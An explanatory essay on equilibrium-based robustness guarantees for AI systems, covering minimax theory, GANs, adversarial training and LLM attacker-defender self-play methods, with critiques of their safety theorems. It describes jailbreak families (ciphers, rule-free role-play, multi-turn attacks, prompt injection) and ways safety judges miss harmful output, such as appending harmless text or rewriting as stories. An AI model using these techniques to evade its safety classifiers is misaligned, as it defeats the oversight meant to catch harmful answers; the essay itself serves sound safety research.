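# What equilibrium-based robustness guarantees promise when attacker and defender are neural networks

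## Games between an attacker and a defender

An equilibrium-based robustness guarantee is a claim that a machine-learning system will withstand attack because its developers trained it against an attacker until neither side could do better by changing alone. In recent work both sides are neural networks. One produces attacks, such as prompts meant to draw dangerous instructions out of a chatbot, the other responds, and training adjusts each to do better against the other. The reasoning behind the guarantee comes from the theory of two-person zero-sum games, which John von Neumann set out in 1928, and it can be explained with a game in which each side has two moves.

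### Two attacks and two filters

Suppose a company runs a chatbot and has two filters, but can run only one on each message. The first filter catches harmful requests hidden in a cipher. The second catches requests disguised as role-play, in which the user asks the chatbot to speak as a character who has no rules. The attacker can use either disguise. Neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. The table shows, with invented numbers, how many of 100 attacks the company blocks in each case.

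| | Cipher attack | Role-play attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher filter | 90 | 50 |
| Role-play filter | 30 | 90 |

Each entry is a payoff, the number that the game assigns to the defender for an outcome. The game is zero-sum because the attacker's payoff is the negative of the defender's, so whatever one player gains, the other loses.

A player who always takes the same action follows a pure strategy. If the company always runs the cipher filter, an attacker who notices will use role-play, and the company blocks 50. If it always runs the role-play filter, the attacker uses ciphers and the company blocks 30. The most a pure strategy can guarantee the company is therefore 50. Game theorists use the term security level for the payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does.

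No pair of pure strategies is stable, because the best responses form a cycle. A best response is a policy that does as well as possible against a fixed opponent. If the defender uses the cipher filter, the attacker's best response is role-play. The defender then does best to switch to the role-play filter, the attacker to switch to ciphers, and the defender to switch back to the cipher filter.

The company does better by choosing its filter at random, which is called a mixed strategy. If it runs the cipher filter with probability p, it blocks an average of 90p + 30(1 − p) = 30 + 60p cipher attacks or 50p + 90(1 − p) = 90 − 40p role-play attacks, depending on which disguise the attacker uses. The first average rises with p and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at p = 0.6. The company then blocks an average of 66 attacks against either disguise. By the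 same calculation, the attacker's best mixture uses ciphers with probability 0.4, and against it the company blocks an average of 66 attacks whichever filter it runs.

These two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing its own policy alone, and 66 is the value of the game. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that every zero-sum game with finitely many actions has such a value, meaning that the most one player can guarantee itself equals the least to which the other can limit it. Karlin and Peres stress in their textbook *Game Theory, Alive* that this holds even if each player knows the other's policy. The attacker may know that the company runs the cipher filter 60 percent of the time, as long as it cannot predict the next random draw.

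A policy is a rule that maps what a player observes to a probability distribution over its actions. The company observes nothing before it picks a filter, so its policy is the single number p. A chatbot observes a prompt, and its policy assigns a probability to every possible response. A player's policy class is the set of policies it can represent. The company's class contains every p from 0 to 1. If the company could not randomize, its class would contain only two policies, and its security level would drop from 66 to 50 with the same filters and the same attacks. For a neural network, the architecture and any constraints on it determine the policy class.

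### Why an equilibrium policy is a guarantee

Write v(D, A) for the defender's average payoff when defender policy D meets attacker policy A, and let D₀ and A₀ be an equilibrium with value V = v(D₀, A₀). By the definition of an equilibrium, A₀ is a best response to D₀. In a zero-sum game, the attacker's best response is the policy that leaves the defender with the least. Every other attacker policy A must therefore leave the defender with at least as much:

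v(D₀, A) ≥ v(D₀, A₀) = V for every A.

This argument assumes nothing about how the attacker thinks or whether anyone has seen the attack before, which is why it appeals to people who build defences. Because D₀ is also a best response to A₀, no other defender policy could guarantee more than V. The argument does depend on the game being zero-sum. If the attacker wanted something other than the defender's loss, its other moves could hurt the defender more than A₀ does, even if none of them were better for the attacker.

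An equilibrium policy in a zero-sum game guarantees the defender at least the value of the game against every attacker the game includes. Nearly every problem with this guarantee arises because the defender's policy is not actually an equilibrium, the real attacker is not one the game includes, or the value is too low to be useful.

The theorem's first condition is that the defender plays the equilibrium policy. If the company runs the cipher filter 80 percent of the time instead of 60, it blocks 78 of every 100 cipher attacks but only 58 of every 100 role-play attacks. An attacker who finds this out will use only role-play and get 42 of every 100 attacks through, instead of 34 at equilibrium. A policy near the equilibrium may still be useful, but its security level is lower than the theorem's, and someone has to work out how much lower.

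The guarantee covers only the attacks included in the game. Suppose the attacker discovers a third disguise, which spreads the request over several innocent-looking messages, and each filter catches only 10 in 100 of these attacks. The company's balanced mixture of the two filters then blocks only 10 in 100 as well. The theorem is still true, because it was about a game with two attacks, but the company is now playing a game with three attacks and a value of 10.

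A defender who secures the value of the game may still suffer harm. With the filters it has, the company can guarantee blocking at most 66 attacks in 100 on average, which lets 34 through. Showing that the defender is safe requires a separate argument that the value is high enough and that the entries in the table track harm in the world. Because the value is an average, it also provides no guarantee about any single message.

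### Generative adversarial networks

The first guarantee of this kind for a pair of neural networks concerned realistic images, not security. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proposed training a generator, which turns random noise into artificial samples, against a discriminator, which outputs the probability that a sample came from the real data. The pair is known as a generative adversarial network, or GAN. The paper likens the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. To understand the guarantee, it helps to reverse these roles and treat the generator as the defender and the discriminator as an attacker that tries to find any difference between the generator's samples and real ones.

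The score, which the discriminator maximizes and the generator minimizes, is

S(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where the first average runs over real samples x and the second over noise z. Fix the generator and ask for the discriminator's best response. At a sample that has density p in the real data and density g among the generator's products, the best output is p/(p + g). For a sample twice as common in the real data as in the generator's output, that comes to 2/3. Substituting this best response into S gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions lie, which is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore minimizes its worst case in exactly one way, by reproducing the distribution of the real data, and the best discriminator then outputs 1/2 everywhere. Against such a generator no discriminator whatever can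 score above −log 4, the score for answering "one half" every time.

With unlimited capacity, the only equilibrium has the generator matching the data. The value of the game is also ideal, since no difference remains for the discriminator to find. But the proof assumes that both players can choose any function. The convergence result also assumes that the discriminator reaches its best response at every step and that small updates apply directly to the generator's distribution rather than to network weights.

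Goodfellow and colleagues were open about the gap. A real generator represents a limited family of distributions, training adjusts its parameters, and the network introduces multiple critical points, places where the gradient vanishes, into the space of those parameters. They defended the use of networks by their excellent performance in practice, "despite their lack of theoretical guarantees". Their experiments departed from the theory in other ways as well. They gave the discriminator a single update for each update of the generator. They also noted that early in training, when the discriminator rejects fakes with confidence, the generator's objective yields too weak a gradient, and they suggested a substitute with the same fixed point. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) is blunter: the results depend on convexity, players in practice are deep networks updated in parameter space,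 and so the results "do not apply". (A discriminator of limited size can also overlook differences that a larger one would find.)

GANs went on to produce very good images anyway. Their success shows that the method works, but it doesn't strengthen the theorem. That distinction matters more for safety than for image quality.

### Adversarial training of classifiers and control policies

The best-known game of this type in security involves classifiers, networks that assign a label to an input such as an image. Changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel its input. Adversarial training, in the form that Madry and colleagues published in 2018, alternates between two steps. The first step finds, for each training example, the small change that most increases the classifier's error. The second updates the classifier to label the changed examples correctly.

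Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) model adversarial training as a zero-sum game in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. The attacker chooses a perturbation for each data point that changes no coordinate by more than a fixed budget ε. The defender chooses the classifier, and the attacker's payoff is the classifier's average loss on the perturbed data. In adversarial training, each side uses gradient steps to approximate a best response to the other's last move. The game does not cover attacks that use perturbations larger than ε or rotate the image.

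Their main result concerns a classifier simple enough to analyse in full, which predicts a label from the sign of a weighted sum of features. Suppose a feature averages +0.1 for one label and −0.1 for the other, and the attacker can shift it by 0.3, enough to reverse its weak correlation with the label. If the classifier gives the feature positive weight, the attacker moves the averages to −0.2 and +0.2, and the retrained classifier no longer gives it positive weight. If the weight has become negative, the attacker pushes the other way, the averages become +0.4 and −0.4, and retraining removes the negative weight. Balcan and colleagues prove that with enough such features and strong enough regularization (a penalty on large weights), this standard method of alternating attacks and retraining never settles. The game still has an equilibrium, in which the classifier ignores all such features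 and is provably robust.

The scheme carries over to control policies, which are networks that act over time, such as by steering a robot or playing a video game. The attacker becomes a second policy that disturbs the first or plays against it, and finding a best response takes a separate training run. In *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2021) treat GANs and players of the strategy game StarCraft II in one framework. In the StarCraft case, the payoff is the probability that one network beats the other. Like von Neumann, they take solving such a game to mean finding a value and, for each player, a policy that secures it no matter what the other does. But the classical theorems require a payoff that is concave in one player's choice and convex in the other's, and a payoff written as a function of network weights generally has neither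 property.

### Language models trained against an attacker model

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel et al., 2026) traces automated red-teaming of language models to work from 2022, which used reinforcement learning to train one model to attack another, rewarding outputs that a toxicity classifier scored as successful. The defender stayed fixed. Developers later trained the defender too, manually alternating between training an attacker and training the defender on the prompts it found. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2025) calls this a "sequential cat-and-mouse game" and argues for training both models at once, since a model's weak points shift as it changes.

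Equilibrium claims arise when the attacker and defender are trained together. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single model plays both roles, and gives a theorem that the defender is safe at equilibrium. Paulus and colleagues use two separate models. Their attacker rewords a harmful or harmless request without changing its intent, the defender answers, and a third language model, the judge, determines the payoff by scoring the responses.

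They also reject the zero-sum form, because an attacker rewarded for whatever the defender lost could win by provoking gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a proper refusal. Instead, they reward the attacker for getting the defender to comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. This probably makes the attacker more useful, but the one-line proof above no longer works. A prompt that provokes gibberish now hurts the defender without rewarding the attacker, so an equilibrium no longer rules out such prompts.

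Commercial developers use related methods. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) presents an attacker model built to find vulnerabilities so that the company can fix them before wider deployment. Constantin's *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (2026) describes a training loop that rewards GPT-Red for successful attacks and a group of defender models for resisting them, and reports that OpenAI used the attacker to harden GPT-5.6. The attacks are prompt injections, instructions hidden in an email, web page or file that a model reads while working. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the defenders also earn reward for finishing their tasks, which keeps them from winning by refusing to do anything.

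Training against an attacker doesn't require a claim about equilibria. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) makes none, though it describes a browser agent that the company keeps retraining against an automated attacker. It concedes that the nature of prompt injection "makes deterministic security guarantees challenging" and promises only to keep making attacks harder.

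### Questions to ask of a claim

When developers claim that a defender is safe because it is at an equilibrium, the following questions are worth asking in order, since a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones irrelevant.

1. What did the authors prove, and under which assumptions?
2. What does the payoff measure, and how well does the judge's score track actual harm?
3. Does the game have an equilibrium when both players must choose from the policy classes of real networks?
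4. Which attackers belong to the game, and what follows for those outside it?
5. Does the training method reach the equilibrium, or can it circle or stop somewhere else?
6. How far below the value can an attacker push the defender that training actually produced?
7. How have defenders trained in this way fared against attackers that they never met in training?

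## What the published safety theorems prove

Two groups have each proved a safety theorem for language models at equilibrium and then used it to guide training. Liu and colleagues proved theirs for Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) proved a stronger theorem in *MAGIC* for a game between two separate models. Both proofs are only a few lines long, so a reader can check their assumptions.

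### The Self-RedTeam theorem

The game has a single round. The attacker sends a prompt x, the defender reads it and gives a response y, and a judge assigns the pair a score r(x, y) between −1 and 1. The game is zero-sum, and the score is the defender's payoff. An unsafe response scores −1 and any safe response scores at least 0. A refusal scores exactly 0, because Liu and colleagues count it as "safe but low-quality". The company with two filters had to choose before it saw the attack, but this defender moves second, so its policy must specify a response to every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends.

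As before, v(D, A) is the defender's average score, and D₀ and A₀ are a Nash equilibrium. The theorem is that D₀ responds safely to every prompt, so that r(x, D₀(x)) ≥ 0 for all x. Liu and colleagues prove it by contradiction:

1. Suppose D₀ gives an unsafe response to some prompt x₀, so that r(x₀, D₀(x₀)) = −1.
2. An attacker who sends x₀ every time would hold D₀ to an average of −1.
3. A₀ is a best response to D₀, so it serves the attacker at least as well as sending x₀ every time. Hence v(D₀, A₀) ≤ −1.
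4. A defender who refuses every prompt would average 0 against A₀.
5. D₀ could therefore gain by switching to constant refusal, which contradicts the assumption that D₀ and A₀ are an equilibrium.

Informally, if the defender had even one flaw, an attacker at equilibrium would always exploit it, and a defender that always failed would do better to refuse everything.

### What the proof assumes

Step 2 requires an attacker that can send any single prompt with certainty. If the attacker's policy class contains no policy that always sends x₀, then A₀ can be the best attacker in its class while D₀ still answers x₀ unsafely. The attacker that Liu and colleagues trained was much more restricted than the one in their proof. It rewrote seed prompts from a dataset, could output at most 2,048 tokens, and was penalized for diverging far from the original model.

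Step 4 requires the defender's policy class to contain at least one policy that is safe on every prompt. Constant refusal is easy to represent, since the network only has to produce the same sentence whatever it reads. (It can also be an equilibrium policy itself when the attacker sends only malicious prompts, as La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, and *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) both show.)

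The judge must also be accurate, because the proof covers only the judge's scores. If the judge gives working instructions for a weapon a score of 0.3, the response counts as safe under the theorem.

Finally, the equilibrium has to be global. Steps 3 and 5 compare the equilibrium policies with very different ones, an attacker that repeats one prompt forever and a defender that refuses everything. At a local equilibrium, neither network can improve through small changes to its weights, but one might still improve by switching to one of these policies, so the guarantee does not apply.

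The equilibrium doesn't have to be exact. If neither player could gain more than ε by switching to any other policy, step 3 gives v(D₀, A₀) ≤ −1 + ε and step 4 gives v(D₀, A₀) ≥ −ε. These bounds contradict each other whenever ε is below 0.5. The margin is generous, but developers can use it only if they have shown that no policy, however different from the current one, does much better for either player.

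### Constraints on the players

In training, Liu and colleagues added rewards that the theorem leaves out. Both players earned reward for keeping their private reasoning separate from their public answer. Each round, the attacker rewrote a harmful or benign seed prompt and earned reward when the judge put the rewrite in the same category as the seed. The benign seeds gave the defender a reason not to refuse everything.

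These extra rewards mean the game is no longer zero-sum, so in an appendix Liu and colleagues reinterpret them as constraints on the two policy classes. The attacker must follow the format and remain able to produce benign prompts. The defender must follow the format and must not refuse benign queries. The payoff is then the safety score alone, and they write that the guarantee "applies verbatim" to the constrained game.

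The constrained guarantee covers only allowed attackers, as the paper acknowledges, and people who attack a deployed chatbot follow no such rules. More seriously, the defender in step 4 refuses everything, which breaks the rule against refusing benign queries. The proof instead needs an allowed defender that answers every benign query and never gives an unsafe response to any query. Such a defender may exist, but it is what the developers are trying to build. Assuming that a network can represent it is a much bigger step than assuming that a network can refuse everything.

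Step 2 has a similar problem, because an attacker who always sends the same harmful prompt x₀ never produces a benign one. Letting the attacker repeat x₀ only when it receives a harmful seed would probably fix this, but that would be a new proof.

No one can impose such constraints exactly on a neural network either, so training replaces them with penalties. Liu and colleagues rely on a standard result that the error stays bounded if the penalties are large enough, but they do not calculate the bound for the penalties they used.

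### Unsafe answers to prompts that nobody sends

The proof treats D₀(x) as one fixed response, but language models usually sample their responses at random. Wen and colleagues point out that, with random responses, a Nash equilibrium guarantees only that the defender's average score on each prompt is at least the value of the game, so individual responses can still score below that value.

Following La Malfa and colleagues, call a prompt malicious if no safe response to it earns more than a refusal does. The attacker does best to send only malicious prompts, and the value of the game is then 0. Now take a prompt that isn't malicious in this sense, such as a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A safe, helpful answer earns h. An unsafe answer, which explains how to use the fumes on someone, earns −1. If the defender gives the unsafe answer with probability q, its average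 score on this prompt is

(1 − q)h − q.

The attacker gains nothing by switching to this prompt as long as the average is at least 0, which holds when q ≤ h/(1 + h). The defender gains nothing by improving its answer, because the attacker never sends the prompt, so the answer never affects the payoff. The pair is therefore still a Nash equilibrium. The defender can answer this prompt unsafely up to half the time if h is 1, and up to 20 percent of the time if h is 0.25.

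On a malicious prompt, h is 0, so the bound on q is also 0. The gap affects requests that have both a useful answer and a dangerous one, such as many questions about medicines, chemicals and computer security.

The size of the gap depends on the payoffs, and those Liu and colleagues used in training are more favourable than those in their theorem. In training, the defender earns the same maximum for refusing a harmful prompt as for answering a benign one safely. If some defender in the class could earn that maximum on every prompt, the value of the game would equal the maximum. Even a small chance of an unsafe answer to a prompt would then give the attacker a reason to send it, so the gap would disappear.

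If no defender in the class is perfect, an equilibrium can again allow some compliance with harmful prompts. A defender loses as much by complying with a harmful prompt as it gains by refusing, so one that complies 20 percent of the time averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the maximum payoff. If the value of the game is 60 percent of the maximum, an equilibrium allows that compliance rate on a harmful prompt the attacker never sends.

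### The subgame-perfect theorem

Wen and colleagues close the gap by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a stronger condition than a Nash equilibrium. The defender must respond optimally to every possible prompt, whether or not the attacker sends it, and the attacker must do as well as it can against that defender. They assume that every prompt has a refusal or some other fallback that scores at least 0, and prove that in such an equilibrium every response the defender gives with positive probability also scores at least 0.

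The proof considers one prompt at a time. Let M be the highest score that any response to the prompt can earn. An optimal defender must average M, since it could always give the top-scoring response. Any lower-scoring response would bring its average below M, so every response it gives must score exactly M. M is at least as high as the fallback's score, and so at least 0. In the cleaning-products example, M is h. Any positive q lowers the average below h, so a subgame-perfect defender never gives the unsafe answer.

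MAGIC's training rewards satisfy the assumption about fallbacks. The defender receives 1 for a safe response and loses 0.5 for a wrongful refusal, so it still receives a total of 0.5 when it refuses a benign question.

This argument doesn't depend on the attacker or on the game being zero-sum. The theorem would therefore also hold in a game that isn't zero-sum, such as the one Paulus and colleagues use, as long as safe fallbacks still scored at least 0. The result follows almost entirely from the definition of the equilibrium: the defender always gives the best-scoring response, so it is safe if the best-scoring responses are safe. Anyone who could show that a trained network responds optimally to every prompt would have little need of the theorem.

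Wen and colleagues acknowledge that finding such an equilibrium is "generally intractable for large language models". They approximate it by alternately training the defender against a frozen attacker and the attacker against a frozen defender, whose current responses are used in place of optimal ones. The defender learns only from prompts that the attacker has just written. On all other prompts, where subgame perfection requires more than a Nash equilibrium does, the method relies on the defender to generalise.

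Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), several of whom also co-wrote MAGIC, call this guarantee "idealized" in *DACE*. They write that in practice training ends up in local optima where the attacker relies on a few successful tactics and the defender forgets how to handle earlier ones.

Neither safety theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* contains a convergence result for a similar attack-defence loop, which holds "under mild assumptions".

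### What Self-RedTeam's training achieved

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and a variant of that Llama model with its safety training removed. Their judge was WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters that labels whether a prompt is harmful, whether a response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal.

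The seeds came from 26,000 prompts in the WildJailbreak dataset, half of them harmful and half benign. The attacker rewrote half of the seeds, and the defender received the rest unchanged. Training lasted 200 steps and took roughly two to four hours on four GPUs. The final recipe also mixed in supervised training on ordinary conversations to preserve the quality of the model's answers.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained defenders on a fixed set of prompts with no live attacker. The table shows attack success rates in percent for Qwen2.5-14B. Both trained versions include the supervised training. They tested the defender-only version on only the first four sets of attacks.

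| Attack | Original model | Defender-only training | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak (disguised harmful prompts) | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| WildGuardTest (disguised harmful prompts) | 16.9 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| HarmBench (attacks prepared on other models) | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| "Do Anything Now" (role-play prompts) | 21.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| PAIR (a model refines each prompt) | 21.8 | – | 10.8 |
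| X-Teaming (conversations of several turns) | 76 | – | 66 |

These are useful improvements for a few hours of training. The model still complied with 96.9 percent of benign prompts phrased to look harmful, down from 99.2 percent before training. Self-RedTeam did considerably better than defender-only training on WildJailbreak, though some of the difference may come from extra data, since the attacker's rewrites gave Self-RedTeam 50 percent more training samples. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two methods performed about equally well on HarmBench and the role-play prompts.

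The X-Teaming test used 50 harmful behaviours, so a fall in the attack success rate from 76 to 66 percent means the attacks succeeded on 33 behaviours instead of 38. The theorem doesn't cover these attacks, because they take several turns and the game has only one.

The theorem does cover WildJailbreak, where each attack is a single prompt. If the theorem's assumptions hold, one unsafe response shows that the trained pair is not at equilibrium. The trained 14-billion-parameter defender responded unsafely to 37% of the prompts. Neither disagreement between judges nor random sampling can explain this, because WildGuard scored both the training and this test, and the evaluation always took the model's most likely output. The pair could still be at equilibrium if the constraints on the attacker excluded these prompts. But they are disguised harmful prompts from the dataset that supplied the seeds,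 so a class of attackers that excluded them would have to be very small.

Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that training was heading the right way, since the defender's success rate against its own attacker levelled off near 100 percent. But the defender-only model also became nearly perfect against its fixed prompts, which they attribute to overfitting. Near-perfect success against a training partner could therefore mean either that training is heading the right way or that the defender is overfitting.

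The attacker also sometimes refused to attack, which is not a best response. When Liu and colleagues sampled attacks from the Llama model, it refused in 1,144 of 4,527 cases, or about 25 percent, while the Qwen models refused in about 0.1 percent of cases or fewer. Liu and colleagues suggest that Llama's safety training carried over into the attacker's role, which is a risk when both players share the same parameters.

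The supervised training also meant that the recommended model wasn't optimizing only the payoff of the game in the theorem. Self-play without it lowered attack success on WildJailbreak to 27.2 percent, but also lowered the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, from 36.9 to 21.0 percent. Adding supervised training restored the win rate to 38.1 percent but raised attack success to 37.2 percent, which is a reasonable trade for a product.

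### What MAGIC and its successor achieved

Wen and colleagues first trained the attacker on examples of 20 ways to disguise a request. They then trained the attacker and defender in alternation, with the classifier Qwen3Guard as the judge, and stopped after 200 steps. In DACE, Yu and colleagues later changed the method so that it rewarded the attacker for covering many combinations of topic and tactic, and kept retraining the defender on old attacks that had worked.

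The next table compares the methods on Qwen2.5-7B, again by attack success rate in percent. TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo automatically search for a prompt that works on the model under attack. The WildJailbreak figures for Self-RedTeam are not comparable with those Liu and colleagues published, because a different judge scored the responses.

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
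| WildJailbreak | 70.1 | 44.2 | 19.8 | 6.8 |
| TAP | 63.8 | 40.0 | 35.6 | 33.4 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0 | 66.9 | 54.7 | 42.8 |
| X-Teaming | 94.9 | 89.9 | 85.4 | 79.1 |

Progress has been fast on the fixed WildJailbreak prompts but much slower against methods that keep searching until they find a weakness. TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo both end in a single prompt, so a defender at MAGIC's subgame-perfect equilibrium would withstand them completely if the judge were right. But the trained defender failed on 36 percent of TAP's targets and 55 percent of AutoDAN-Turbo's.

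MAGIC's results also raise doubt about how much the game itself contributes to safety. When Wen and colleagues froze the attacker and trained only the defender, attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 12.7 percent of the time, compared with 19.8 percent for the full method. The full method was more helpful, complying with 94.5 percent of the harmless questions in a test of excessive refusal, compared with 81.2 percent for the frozen-attacker version. In this experiment, a learning attacker seems to have done more for the defender's helpfulness than for its safety, although Liu and colleagues argue that fixing either player "nullifies the safety guarantee".

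Wen and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other and concluded that the game stabilizes and reaches an equilibrium. A stable success rate is weak evidence for this, because the rate can also stabilize when the attacker gets worse, and a defender's record against a weakened attacker is little evidence of its safety. Yu and colleagues tried MAGIC's attacker on four models it hadn't trained against. After 150 training steps it succeeded 43.9 percent of the time on average, but after 300 steps it succeeded only 14.3 percent of the time, well below the 33.5 percent for an untrained attacker. MAGIC's own runs stopped at step 200, so they may have ended before the worst of this decline.

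### How the authors read the theorem

Liu and colleagues present the theorem mainly as a reason to train this way. They write that reaching an exact equilibrium with no harmful responses is "challenging in practice", and they call self-play "a principled path toward safer models". In the abstract of their conference paper, they promise safe responses only "if the game converges to Nash Equilibrium", and in the appendix they add that the theorem is "not a guarantee of convergence to one". They make a stronger claim in one sentence of the main text, where they call a fully secure language model "the theoretical endpoint of our training procedure", which would be true only if training ended at an equilibrium.

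Natasha Jaques, one of the paper's two senior authors, kept the condition in a talk on the work at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety organization (Jaques, 2025, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*). Jaques said that the defender is fully safe "if the game converges to the Nash" and that the game is "at least pointing us in the right direction". The written summary published with the talk omits the condition and describes the defender as having theoretical guarantees against any adversarial prompt.

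Jaques also argued that training both players together forces the attacker to find more diverse attacks and "eventually cover the entire space of attacks". The theorem doesn't prove this, and the attacker in the experiments didn't come close to covering that space. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 250 of the trained attacker's prompts by main tactic, using a list of 35 tactics. Five tactics accounted for 99 percent of the prompts. An attacker trained against a fixed defender was even less diverse, with the same main tactic in 86 percent of its prompts.

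The talk's headline figure was a reduction in harmful outputs of up to 95 percent. This matches the result for Llama 3.1 on undisguised harmful requests, where attack success fell from 6.3 to 0.3 percent. Across all harmful-request tests, the average relative improvement for the four models that already had safety training was 33 to 45 percent.

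## What the game's payoff measures

Both safety theorems cover only the judge's scores, so their practical value depends on how often judges rate dangerous responses as safe and on what else the developers reward.

### How often judges miss unsafe responses

Researchers measure a judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with human labels for the same responses. The miss rate is the share of unsafe responses that the judge passes as safe, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe responses that it flags as unsafe. Misses undermine a safety guarantee, while false alarms make attacks look more successful than they are and penalize a defender for harmless answers.

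*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four publicly available judges, including WildGuard, the judge used in Self-RedTeam's training. The test used 100 responses, half of which human annotators had labelled harmful. The researchers then altered the responses without removing the harmful content, either by having a language model rewrite them as stories or by attaching harmless text. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses each judge missed.

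| Judge | Original responses | Rewritten as stories | Long harmless text at the end | Harmless text at both ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2 | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 28 |
| HarmBench classifier | 12 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 70 | 28 | 90 |

Each of the 50 harmful responses accounts for two percentage points, so small differences in miss rate mean little, but the large ones are hard to dismiss. WildGuard had the lowest miss rate on the original responses, yet it missed every harmful response when harmless text followed it. The HarmBench classifier did better, but its miss rate rose to 94 percent when the added text was long enough.

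Eiras and colleagues added the text themselves, though they think an attacker could probably get some models to add it. A game with WildGuard as the judge doesn't discourage such padding, because the padded answer scores as safe. A long answer can also hide harm if the classifier receives only part of it. In their safety tests, Liu and colleagues sent the classifier only the first 512 tokens of each answer.

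Newer judges built on stronger models also miss many successful attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini to score attacks on leading commercial models and checked its verdicts against human labels for 600 attempts. They counted an attack as successful only if the response complied with the request, stayed on the attacker's topic and contained enough of the harmful details listed in a rubric. The judge wrongly counted only 2.3 percent of failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6 percent of successful attacks overall and 33 percent of those in biology. Strictness makes sense for a public ranking, where false positives would make a company's safeguards look weaker than they are, but as a training signal the same rule would reward almost a quarter of a defender's dangerous answers as if they were safe.

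*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge built from several models. The judge decodes ciphers where necessary, then scores separately whether a response treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives practical help. On 859 human-labelled responses, the judge missed 16.4 percent of the hazardous ones and flagged 37.9 percent of the safe ones as hazardous.

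These error rates can't hold for the benchmark itself. A judge that flags 37.9 percent of safe responses and a larger share of hazardous ones would flag at least 37.9 percent of any set, but the judge flagged only 18.65 percent of the benchmark's responses to attacks. The labelled responses were probably harder to classify than those in the benchmark. A judge's error rate depends on the responses it judges, and it may be quite different for a defender that has trained against that judge.

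When most responses are refusals, a judge can have high overall agreement and still miss a large share of the successful attacks. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) describes judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters that agreed with a frontier model on nearly four fifths of a set of responses, yet under-reported successful attacks by more than a factor of twenty. They tended to misclassify compliance as evasion when the request was framed as fiction or put in the past tense. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), GPT-4, an older and larger judge, agreed with human experts on 92 of 100 responses but missed 13.2 percent of the harmful ones. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recent judges reported attack success rates for the same model that differed by about 30 percent.

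Errors in the other direction can be just as large. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses to attacks, all flagged as harmful by an automatic judge, and found only 1,437 (22 percent) harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these responses. This test was unusually hard because it left out every response the first judge had passed, including nearly all the plain refusals. For the same reason, it reveals little about harmful responses that judges miss.

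It shows that adding more judges may not help much, because on some topics the judges were almost unanimous and still wrong. It also shows that false alarms can inflate an attack's measured success rate. The Best-of-N attack resamples a prompt with small random changes, up to 10,000 times. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of any attack before correction for false alarms and the lowest after. An attacker trained in a zero-sum game has a similar incentive to cause false alarms, since it gets the same payoff from a false alarm as from a dangerous answer.

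### What the miss rate does to the guarantee

Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 300 of 1,000 harmful prompts. Training then removes every response that the judge would flag and leaves the others in their original proportions. If u is the original unsafe share, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the unsafe share after training is

um / (um + (1 − u)(1 − f)).

The table applies this formula to the error rates above, with all figures in percent.

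| Judge | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Unsafe share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, original responses | 2 | 12 | 1.0 |
| WildGuard, responses rewritten as stories | 12 | 6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 13.2 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini with three tests | 23.6 | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| MLCommons judge | 16.4 | 37.9 | 10.2 |
| WildGuard, harmless text at both ends | 100 | 0 | 30.0 |

(The MLCommons judge leaves a larger unsafe share than GPT-5.4 mini, despite missing less, because its false alarms also remove many safe responses.)

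In every row, the judge's measured attack success rate would be zero after training. Developers can't correct that figure with a miss rate measured before training, because the only unsafe responses the trained defender still gives are those the judge misses, which makes the judge's miss rate 100 percent.

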